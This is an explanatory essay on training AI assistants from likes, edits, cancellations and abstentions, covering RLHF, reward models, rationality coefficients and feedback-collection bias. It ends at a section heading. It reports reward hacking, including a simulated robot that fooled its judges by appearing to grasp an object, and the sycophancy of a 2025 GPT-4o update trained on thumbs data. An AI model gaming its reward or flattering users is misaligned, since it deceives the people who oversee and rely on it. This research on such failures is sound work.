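# Training AI systems on likes, overrides and abstentions

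## Likes, overrides and abstentions, and the standard method they are compared with

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements of their outputs. Usually, a developer pays people to compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict their choices, and then adjusts the assistant until its answers score well under that model. People who use the finished product also judge it when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rewrite a sentence, cancel an action or say that they can't tell. Each of these acts gives different information about what the person wanted, and a developer has to turn each one into a number to use it in training.

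Suppose a user asks an assistant to write to a supplier about a late order. The assistant drafts an email and offers to send it. The user sees a thumb up, a thumb down and a "can't tell" button under the draft.

A *like* is a one-sided binary approval of a single output, meaning that the user approves the output without comparing it with another. Clicking a thumbs-up or a heart is a like, and so is a programmer's keystroke accepting a suggested line of code. A thumbs-down is a *dislike*.

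The user may skip the thumbs and act on the draft. An *override* is any act in which a person replaces, edits, takes over or stops what the system did. If the user changes "We demand an explanation" to "Could you tell us what happened?", the override is also a *correction*, since it supplies a better output. If the assistant has already started to send the email and the user hits cancel, the override is a *stop*, which halts the system without showing what it should have done. The user may have cancelled because the tone or the address was wrong, or because the parcel had already arrived.

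Pressing "can't tell" is an *abstention*, an explicit refusal to judge. Pressing none of the buttons is *silence*, which is harder to interpret because the user may have been content, been annoyed, or not noticed the buttons.

An abstention is always something a user does in response to the model's behaviour. *Declining* is the model's own choice not to answer or act. For example, an assistant can reply that it will not write a threatening letter, or a coding assistant can show no suggestion when it has little information. Declining is part of the model's behaviour, so a user can like, dislike or override it.

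### The standard method

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model trained to predict text from the internet, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible output in a given context. For the supplier email, it spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible drafts, and the developer gets one by sampling. Training changes these probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting supervised model was the starting point for the rest of their training.

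The developer then collects comparisons by sampling two answers to the same prompt and asking a person to pick the better one. The two answers and the person's choice make a *preference pair*. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

People cannot judge every answer that the policy produces during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a reward, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that having people score all of it would be prohibitively expensive. They instead used a *reward model*, a second model that is trained on a limited number of human judgements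 and then scores outputs in people's place.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to the choices people make:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at zero, comes close to 1 for large positive numbers, and comes close to 0 for large negative numbers. Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

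If the reward model gives a short, polite draft a score of 1.2 and a long-winded one a score of 0.2, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that people will choose the short draft about 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the prediction.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that its predictions better match the recorded choices. The *loss* measures the mismatch for each pair and equals −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the person chose the short draft, which the model scored higher, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the long-winded one, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores together almost three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart in the first case. Over thousands of pairs, these adjustments produce scores that fit most of the choices. They cannot fit all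 of them, because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the match with the figure in the example is a coincidence). When they tested reward models on contractors whose choices were not used in training, the models predicted about 70% of the choices correctly.

Because adding 5 to every score changes nothing, preference pairs can't determine what a score of zero means. Two dreadful drafts can produce the same preference pair as two excellent ones. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. The same property also means that a judge's generosity doesn't affect comparisons. A judge who would give every draft five points more than a stricter judge still makes the same choice between two drafts. Generosity does affect likes, because a thumbs up depends both on how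 good the draft was and on how readily the user gives them.

In the last step the developer trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward alone would be a poor guide. The reward model has learned from answers of the kind that earlier versions of the policy wrote, and far from those its scores are guesses. A policy that chases the scores for long enough ends up with answers that score well and that people dislike, a case of *reward hacking*: raising the measured reward by behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want. To hold this back, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

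r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π_start(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model gave it, and λ, which Ouyang and colleagues write as β, sets how heavily the difference is penalized. Suppose training has made a draft ten times as probable as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with λ at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.23, and a draft with a score of 1.2 counts as about 0.97. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, hence the name *KL penalty*. A large λ keeps the policy close to where it started, while a small one lets it follow the reward model further, including its errors.

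### What the method needs and a product seldom supplies

The standard method needs two answers to the same prompt, but a product normally shows only one. The user with the late order gets a single draft and edits it or doesn't, so no one learns how a second draft would have done. Some products do collect pairs from their users. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert shows a ChatGPT screen that asks the user to choose between two answers side by side, and notes that image generators such as Midjourney present several pictures for every request. The two ChatGPT answers are so alike that he uses them to show how noisy such data can be.

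The standard method also needs people willing to judge responses, and in practice the developer pays them. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the developer to discard part of the early batches for poor quality. Users have no obligation to give feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found heart reactions on about 0.1% of the model's messages in Meta's AI chatbot. They describe user feedback as sparse, usually binary and occasionally adversarial, without the control that a developer has over pairs from hired annotators.

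The standard method, in its simplest form, also forces a choice, so raters can't answer "both are fine" or "I have no idea". Lambert describes an eight-point scale that runs from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint. For training, developers reduce these ratings to a choice between A and B. Practice is somewhat looser. The public comparison site Arena offers a "tie" button, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and Christiano and colleagues let theirs mark two clips as equal or incomparable. But users at work can avoid the question altogether, and they usually do.

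The user still has one advantage over any hired judge, which is knowing what the email was for. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and acknowledged that the contractors might get this wrong because they hadn't written the prompts themselves. An annotator comparing two letters to a supplier can tell which one reads better, but only the buyer knows whether they want to keep the supplier or get rid of it. An edit or a cancelled email can reveal which.

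### From single signals to pairs and back

Learning from a yes or no on a single output is older than learning from pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that early systems learned directly from rewards people gave, or from their advice and criticism about single actions. One notable system was TAMER, which Knox and Stone tested on Tetris and on a simulated car that has to rock its way up a hill (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009).

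A person watched a TAMER program play and pressed one of two keys to approve or disapprove. The program fitted a model of these key presses and then made the move that the model predicted the person would approve of most. It learned nothing when the person pressed neither key because, Knox and Stone explained, the trainer might have stopped paying attention or might have walked away satisfied. With nine people as trainers, the Tetris programs cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game, when the other learning methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer. TAMER's advantage was that it learned quickly, but some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, far more than TAMER ever did. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as a program improves. If they are right, the same key press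 means something different at the end of training than it did at the start.

Comparisons entered the field in 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to large neural networks in 2017. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each judgement took three to five seconds. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks. They needed human feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same work, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took less than an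 hour of one person's time. The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, and the judges approved because it appeared to be grasping the object.

InstructGPT applied the method to language in 2022, with about 40 contractors as judges. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured broader human values. The term RLHF at first meant learning from comparisons, but Kaufmann and colleagues observe that researchers now also use it for learning from yes-or-no criticism, corrections and implicit feedback.

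By 2025 companies had products with very large numbers of users, and they returned to using single-output signals. That April, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward in an update to GPT-4o. The update made the model markedly more prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the thumbs data among several changes that together weakened the main reward. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a *user-signal model*, a reward model that predicts whether real users will give a certain reaction, here a heart. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, and in a live test the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them.

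The code editor Cursor trains its Tab feature, which proposes a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, without a reward model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company turns each acceptance or rejection directly into a reward. Cursor releases new versions to users many times a day so that it can learn from *on-policy data*, which is feedback on the outputs of the version currently in training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company extended the approach to Composer, its larger coding model, in 2026.

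Meta's work on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger kept much closer to the standard method. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had millions of real users but still took their main reward from Bradley–Terry models fitted to annotators' rankings, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five user signals: hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written comments, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only the thumbs up and the continued conversation, and used them to select training examples. They consider it an open research question how to use such signals well as a reward in reinforcement learning.

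## What each signal says about what the person wants

A developer who wants to train on a like, an edit or a cancelled email needs a rule that connects the act to what the user wanted. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single rule, which is to treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. For example, a user who cancels an email could have let it go out, and a user who rewrites one sentence could have rewritten another, or none.

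The developer has to decide what the options were and what behaviour each one stands for. A cancel button has no value to the user in itself, but pressing it leads to a course of events in which the email stays unsent, and the user may value that. Once every option stands for some behaviour, the developer can give each a reward, r, meaning how much the person values that behaviour. The probability that the person picks option c is then

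P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options. The *rationality coefficient*, β, describes how reliably the person's feedback follows their true preferences. (It has nothing to do with the penalty weight for which Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter.) If one draft is worth a point more than another, a person with β at 1 picks it 73% of the time. With β at 3 the figure is 95%, and with β at 0.1 it is 52%, little better than a coin toss.

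Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula for a developer who knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of error would produce that average, and the exponential formula adds the least further information. This makes it a sensible default for someone who knows little about how people err, but it does not show that people really err that way.

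### The probability of each signal

In a comparison the options are the two drafts on the screen, and the formula reduces to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · (r_A − r_B))

With β at 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula from the standard method.

A like involves only one draft, so the other option is harder to see. Jeon and colleagues draw on studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. On this reading, approval stands for what the system did and disapproval stands for what the person had expected. The value of the expected behaviour works as a personal threshold, τ:

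P(approve) = σ(β · (r_draft − τ_user))

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) uses a version without noise, in which each user approves every item that scores above their own threshold and rejects the rest.

However, users who approve of a draft don't always click. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) accounts for this by giving pleased and displeased users different probabilities of reacting. A missing thumbs-up would mean displeasure if every pleased user clicked, but it is almost no evidence of displeasure if only one pleased user in a hundred does.

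For a correction, the options are all the drafts that the user could have produced by editing, including the original left alone. The idea comes from robotics, where a person pushes a robot arm off its path and the learner treats that push as a choice among all possible pushes. Editing takes work, and Jeon and colleagues note that one can extend the formula to people who weigh reward against their own effort. For text, the extension could look like this:

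P(edit y into y′) ∝ exp(β · (r(y′) − k(y, y′)))

Here k is the effort of turning draft y into y′, in the same units as reward, and leaving the draft alone takes no effort. Suppose a draft has a reward of 1.2 and the user could raise it to 1.5 with an edit that takes 0.4 of effort. The user will probably leave it, because the effort exceeds the gain of 0.3. An untouched draft therefore shows only that no improvement seemed worth the effort. Many developers would simplify this by treating the original and edited text as an ordinary preference pair, which ignores the effort.

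A stop is a choice between halting and doing nothing:

P(stop) = σ(β · (r_halted − r_continued))

When the person stops the robot, the halted course of events is everything up to the stop, followed by no further action. Jeon and colleagues adapted this idea from the off-switch game, in which a person can turn a robot off before it acts. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) lets the person see the robot's whole plan and choose any moment to stop it, so the timing is informative too. If the user lets the assistant write the email and look up the address, then cancels at the moment of sending, the user preferred stopping there to stopping earlier.

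Jeon and colleagues give no formula for abstention. The nearest thing is the "About Equal" answer that *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds to comparisons. It assumes that people have a minimum difference they can perceive, written δ here. With β at 1, one way to express this is

P(A) = σ(r_A − r_B − δ) and P(B) = σ(r_B − r_A − δ)

with the remaining probability going to "about equal". If δ is 1 and the drafts are equally good, the person answers "about equal" 46% of the time. If they are three points apart, this falls to about 10%. The answer is therefore evidence that the two rewards are close. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) tested whether that evidence is useful by simulating people with 100 different reward functions. Learning from the "About Equal" answers worked better than discarding them in three of four robot tasks, and made very little difference in the fourth.

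"Can't tell" covers more than "about equal". A user may press it because the drafts are equally good, or because they have no idea how formal this supplier expects them to be. If u is the probability that the user is unable to judge, then

P(abstain) = u + (1 − u) · P(about equal)

When u is large and has nothing to do with the quality of the drafts, an abstention provides almost no information about the reward.

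### A worked example

The developer combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the observed act under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a user wants either short answers or detailed ones, and the developer starts by giving each possibility a 50% probability. The assistant writes a fairly short draft and the user likes it. A user who wants short answers would like such a draft with probability 0.6, and one who wants detail with probability 0.3. Multiplying each by the starting 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.15, so the probability that the user wants short answers rises to 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%.

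Next, the user cuts some of the text from another draft. The probability of this edit is 0.4 for a user who wants short answers and 0.05 for one who wants detail. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities of each hypothesis gives 0.267 and 0.017, so the probability that the user wants short answers is now 94%. Finally, the user skips a third draft. If the skip is equally likely under both hypotheses, the probability stays at 94%.

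Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. It was 2 for the like, 8 for the edit and 1 for the skip. The edit moved the estimate further than the like did because someone who wants detail would rarely cut text. If the user had corrected a misspelt name instead, the ratio would have been close to 1 and the edit would have been almost as uninformative as the skip.

A neural network can represent too many reward functions for a developer to track the probability of each one, so developers usually search for the function that makes the recorded acts most probable. Fitting a reward model to preference pairs is one example, and the same procedure works with the other formulas.

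Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the acts are independent once the user's wishes are known. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that earlier methods for learning from pushes on a robot treated each correction as an independent event, and proposes learning from the sequence instead. The same problem can occur with text when a user decides that an email is too long and makes three cuts in a row. If the developer counts each cut as separate evidence with a ratio of 8, that one decision produces odds of 512 to 1.

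### What unlimited feedback would leave open

In the example, more feedback would bring the developer closer to certainty, but no amount of it would settle some questions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones for several kinds of data. A reward function is partially identifiable if other reward functions would produce exactly the same data, even in unlimited quantity. This is a problem only when those functions lead to different decisions.

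As noted earlier, preference pairs don't determine the absolute level of the reward. Each prompt has its own unknown level, because people don't compare responses across prompts, such as a supplier email with a birthday poem. This doesn't affect which draft of the email is best, but it matters when deciding whether that draft is good enough to send.

Comparing pairs of drafts can show how much better one is than the other, but only because people make mistakes. If users always picked the better draft, a one-point gap and a ten-point gap would produce the same choices. With exponential noise and β at 1, a 73% majority indicates a one-point gap and a 95% majority a three-point gap. Skalse and colleagues therefore found that noisy comparisons can determine the reward more precisely than perfect ones, which give only an order. An order isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. A blunt email might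 win a refund or lose the supplier, and ranking a refund above nothing and nothing above losing the supplier doesn't settle whether the risk is worth taking. Skalse and colleagues stress that the sizes can be recovered only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and the developer sees many choices for each pair. The developer must also know β, since a 73% majority fits both a one-point gap with β at 1 and a half-point gap with β at 2.

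Likes do indicate how good a draft is, but only relative to the user's threshold. If every draft were a point better and every user expected a point more, the clicks would be the same. If users share a threshold, it serves as a common zero point, which pairwise comparisons lack. When thresholds differ, the developer needs many users to rate the same item. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an item's score equals the share of randomly chosen users who would approve it. A message from an assistant usually has only one reader, so the developer can't measure this share.

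In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), paid workers scored single responses from 1 to 5 and rarely changed their score within a session. A model that used text features and the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. The paper attributes this partly to workers' differing tendencies to score high or low.

More ratings may reduce the problem. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on thumbs up and thumbs down from separate conversations, then tested whether it could rank answers within a conversation. It did worse than a model trained on preference pairs, but the gap became marginal above 100,000 samples. Differences in how generously people rate could average out as long as they are unrelated to what people ask for. If generous users mostly want poems and strict ones mostly want legal letters, the model will learn to score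 poems above legal letters.

A correction shows which way the user wanted to change the draft, but not necessarily how far. The user thought the edited draft was enough of an improvement to justify the effort, but someone who cuts a 300-word draft to 200 words might have preferred 100 and run out of patience. The sentences the user left alone may be good or merely tolerable.

Edits can also change things by accident. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had robots learn a person's objective from pushes, which most earlier robots had resisted as disturbances. People's pushes are often imprecise, so the researchers designed their method to reduce unintended learning. Similarly, a user might delete a paragraph from an email because of its tone and lose the delivery date too.

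When a user stops the assistant, this shows only that stopping seemed better to the user than letting it continue. That judgment depends on the user's guess about what the assistant was going to do, so the user may cancel an email that would have been fine.

Combining signals can close some of these gaps. Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, provided that each rules out something the other doesn't. But most of the sources they studied are ambiguous in similar ways, so combining them doesn't always help. Pairs and likes look like a good combination, since pairs determine differences within a prompt and likes can connect the levels of different prompts. How well likes do this depends on how well the assumption of a shared threshold holds.

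### How much information a signal can carry

Information theory puts an upper limit on what a yes-or-no signal can tell anyone. If the answer is yes with probability p, the average information in bits is at most

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A comparison that is equally likely to go either way (p = 0.5) carries at most 1 bit. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of messages (p = 0.001), which limits the signal to about 0.011 bits per message. The developer would need almost 90 messages to match one evenly split comparison. A heart carries about 10 bits, but the other 999 messages in every thousand carry about 0.0014 bits each.

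These limits measure how unpredictable the signal is, not how much it reveals about the reward. A user who chooses between two drafts by tossing a coin produces 1 bit per choice, but none of that information is about the drafts. To find how much a choice reveals about the reward, the developer subtracts from the signal's total uncertainty the part that would remain for someone who already knew the reward. If users pick the better of two drafts 73% of the time, that part is 0.84 bits, so each choice carries only about 0.16 bits about which draft is better.

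Real annotators lose a good deal of information in this way. The students who labelled data for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. If each comparison has a right answer, and two annotators are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each must be right about 82% of the time on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness. When either answer is equally likely to be right beforehand, one annotator's choice would then carry about 0.3 bits of information about which is more helpful and 0.6 about which is less harmful. These figures don't apply if the students disagreed because they wanted different things, since their choices would not reflect a single reward.

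Hearts probably lose even more information, because a click also depends on the user's habits and mood, and on whether they noticed the button. The 0.011 bits is an upper limit, and the click rate alone isn't enough to work out the true figure.

Jeon and colleagues propose choosing between types of feedback by how much each is expected to change the learner's belief about the reward. They tried this in gridworlds, small maps on which a program must find a path across coloured squares. *Demonstrations*, in which the person shows the whole path, were the most useful feedback at first. Comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

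### What happens when β is wrong

The value of a signal depends on β, and developers often set it to 1 for every type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested the consequences in gridworlds with simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons and stops. Their learner first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about rewards it already knew, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people made many mistakes, this learner had much lower *regret* (the amount of true reward lost by acting on the learned one) than a learner that assumed a β of 1, and did about as well as one that had the true value.

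Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with a short proof. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

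Suppose a user whose true β is 1 compares five pairs of drafts, and the drafts in each pair are one point apart. The only alternative to the user's true ranking reverses the order of every pair, and the learner starts with even odds between the two. About one such user in eight will choose the worse draft at least three times. If this user does so exactly three times, a learner that assumes a β of 1 still gives the true ranking a 27% chance, and a few more answers can correct the error. A learner that assumes a β of 5 gives the true ranking less than a 1% chance. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise assuming a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

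A single β also fits poorly when some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give both demonstrations and comparisons for five different rewards, and used slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which type of feedback to ask for. Seven people is a small sample, but the result agrees with the simulations. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-up given in half a second and an edit that took two minutes should probably have different values of β.

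Those coefficients are harder to obtain outside a laboratory, because the participants were told which reward to pursue, while a product's users have their own aims. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate β while treating the reward as unknown, but leave that to future work.

### Which signals narrow down the reward fastest

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of feedback. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the right answer chooses examples for a learner. The teacher in this study never makes a mistake, so each piece of feedback rules out every reward function inconsistent with it. The study measured how much of the space of possible reward functions remained.

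With between one and twenty pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest possibilities for what the person wants, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A demonstration rules out many possibilities at once because it shows that the best action beats every alternative at each step, while each of the other signals supplies a single inequality. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after about 15 pieces of feedback. The gains from corrections and stops levelled off because later ones mostly ruled out the same possibilities as earlier ones.

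In the gridworld that Larian and colleagues plotted, with unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least uncertainty about what the person wanted and stops left the most. They proved that the result for comparisons holds generally, apart from degenerate cases. A stop compares a course of events with a shortened version of itself, so it can't reveal anything about features that never appeared in it. For example, a developer can't learn how a user feels about emails in French from the user cancelling one in English.

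These rankings apply only partly to an assistant. The proof allows comparisons between any two paths, and their advantage over corrections comes entirely from pairs with different starting points. The two answers in an ordinary preference pair share a prompt, which is the equivalent of a starting point. If all pairs were like this, unlimited comparisons and unlimited corrections would leave open the same possibilities for what the person wants.

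The advantage of demonstrations on a small budget depends on the teacher being careful. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people are error-prone, even if they are equally error-prone at both. A careless demonstrator can take many possible paths, most of which reveal little, whereas a comparison can be restricted to two informative ones.

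Stops ranked last, but in one test on maps with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly chosen stops taught the learner more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops clustered where the program was about to enter the lava, while two random paths seldom differed in how much lava they crossed. Cancelled emails may be valuable for a similar reason, since people are most likely to intervene when something is about to go badly wrong.

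### When people don't choose this way

All these calculations rely on people making the kind of errors the exponential formula describes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit it perfectly. Suppose readers pick the worse draft more often when both drafts are long, because they get tired. Under the formula, frequent errors imply a small difference in reward, so the fitted model will give all long drafts about the same reward.

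Ghosal and colleagues tested whether adjusting β could compensate for three systematic errors. Their simulated people either neglected later consequences, paid attention only to the most intense moments, or misjudged the odds of good and bad outcomes. Estimating β reduced regret for the first two errors but didn't help with misjudged odds. Even where it helped, a learner with an exact model of the error often did much better. In some settings, every candidate reward explained the biased behaviour about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the true one.

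Order effects are another kind of error that β can't account for. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, workers compared each response with the previous one and preferred the current response 70% of the time, which the paper treats as a strong bias. In the formula, only the rewards of the two responses matter, so their order should make no difference. A developer can randomize the order or add a term for it to the formula, but lowering β would only make the workers look less reliable in general.

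The developer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk whenever the options are implicit. They simulated people who could either correct a robot or switch it off, so that the choice between the two was itself informative. On a map where every available correction led through lava, switching the robot off was strong evidence that the person wanted to avoid lava. A learner that considered the unused option had lower regret than one that ignored it, as long as people chose their type of feedback sensibly. When people chose it at random, a learner that assumed they had chosen sensibly had high regret. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping that assumption for such people. A user who cancels an email without editing it may have decided that no edit could fix it, or may never have noticed that the draft was editable.

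## Choosing which signals to collect and recording them

Before training, a developer has to decide which signals the product will collect. The developer could put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the supplier email, or only record what the user does with the draft. They could also send the draft to a paid annotator, wait a week to see whether the supplier replied, or ask about tone and accuracy separately. These choices determine whose opinions get into the training data.

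### Who responds

Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are happy with their drafts and 100 are not. If 1% of the happy users click "like" and 10% of the unhappy ones click "dislike", the developer receives 9 likes and 10 dislikes. Only 47% of the clicks are likes, although 90% of users are happy. This is an example of *selection bias*, in which the people who give feedback differ systematically from those who don't. More data doesn't help, since a million users would produce 9,000 likes and 10,000 dislikes. A developer who knew both response rates could divide the counts by them to recover the true numbers, but estimating the rates means asking a random sample of users whether they are happy and getting most of them to answer.

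The interface causes some of this bias. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay. Eight had no feedback tool. The rest almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some products accepted both kinds on the web but only negative feedback on phones, so their phone users would look less satisfied than their web users even if they weren't.

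The researchers also had 24 eBay employees evaluate existing tools, and tested a prototype on 13 eBay users. The users mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives, and one complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". But when asked to imagine that the AI had produced something harmful, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. A collection of dislikes may therefore contain many dull answers but few dangerous ones. Frik and colleagues recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" option. The prototype test can show what confuses users, but it can't show how common the confusion is, because only 13 people took part and they were responding to imagined problems.

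### When ratings and results disagree

Even if everyone responded, their ratings might not measure what the developer cares about. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants used a version that, before drafting, asked them to specify the reader, aim and scope and then choose how to break down the task. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window and document editor, as everyone did for the second brief.

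A language model scored the briefs on seven criteria, each from 1 to 4. The first briefs scored 0.089 points higher on average when the assistant had asked the extra questions. Human raters scored a sample of 107 briefs and found a larger advantage, 0.44 points. However, participants who had answered the questions rated the assistant 0.342 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control, reported a higher mental load and took about 28 minutes instead of 16.

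Training on those helpfulness ratings would teach the assistant to stop asking questions. Someone who spends another 11 minutes on a slightly better brief may reasonably find the assistant less helpful. But participants gave their ratings before they could know about a later benefit. Their second briefs also scored higher, by 0.070 points, even though they no longer had the extra questions and took about as long as the other group. The experiment was not preregistered, so the researchers had not publicly committed to their analysis in advance.

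*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) found a similar limit to likes in a study of gratitude writing. Among participants who rated at least one of the AI's writing prompts, those who liked more of them reported a better user experience (correlation 0.33), but showed no significant difference in how their well-being changed.

These results are a reason to use paid annotators alongside users. Users know what they wanted and how much time and effort it took to get it. Annotators can judge the finished work without having gone through the process, and the developer can avoid the selection bias in voluntary clicks by choosing which outputs they see.

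They are also a reason to collect some feedback later, although people may not return to give it. Only 159 of the 297 participants in the Microsoft experiment returned for a test three days later. Among those who did, 65% of the people who had used the questions remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Later results can also be too noisy to distinguish a good assistant from a bad one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing after feedback from either sycophantic or objective assistants. Quality rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and final quality did not differ significantly between assistants.

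A short delay before measuring can be a useful compromise. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) counts how many suggestions programmers accept, then measures accepted and retained characters after 30 seconds and after five minutes. A suggestion that a programmer accepts and soon deletes counts as accepted but does badly on the later measurements. In one experiment, the margin of error was about 12 percentage points for both acceptances and the five-minute measurement, so waiting barely reduced precision.

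### One judgement or several

Scoring each criterion separately can show which qualities improved, which an overall score would hide. In the Microsoft experiment, human raters scored the first briefs written with the extra questions 1.2 points higher for feasibility but almost the same for argument quality.

Ordinary users find criteria harder to apply than annotators do. Most of the eBay users considered a list of eight possible complaints manageable, but they mainly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous. The eBay employees had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Users see only the label on the button, without the definitions that annotators can learn before they start.

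A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can also be ambiguous. When an answer contained both text and product listings, people disagreed about whether the thumb below it rated the listings, the whole answer or the feature in general. Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs with optional reasons and a text box, and a label identifying what the user is rating. The reasons help find faults, but only users willing to take another step provide them.

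The developer must also decide which reaction to use, and Meta's criteria for choosing hearts belong with the training method in the next section.

### Reading satisfaction from behaviour

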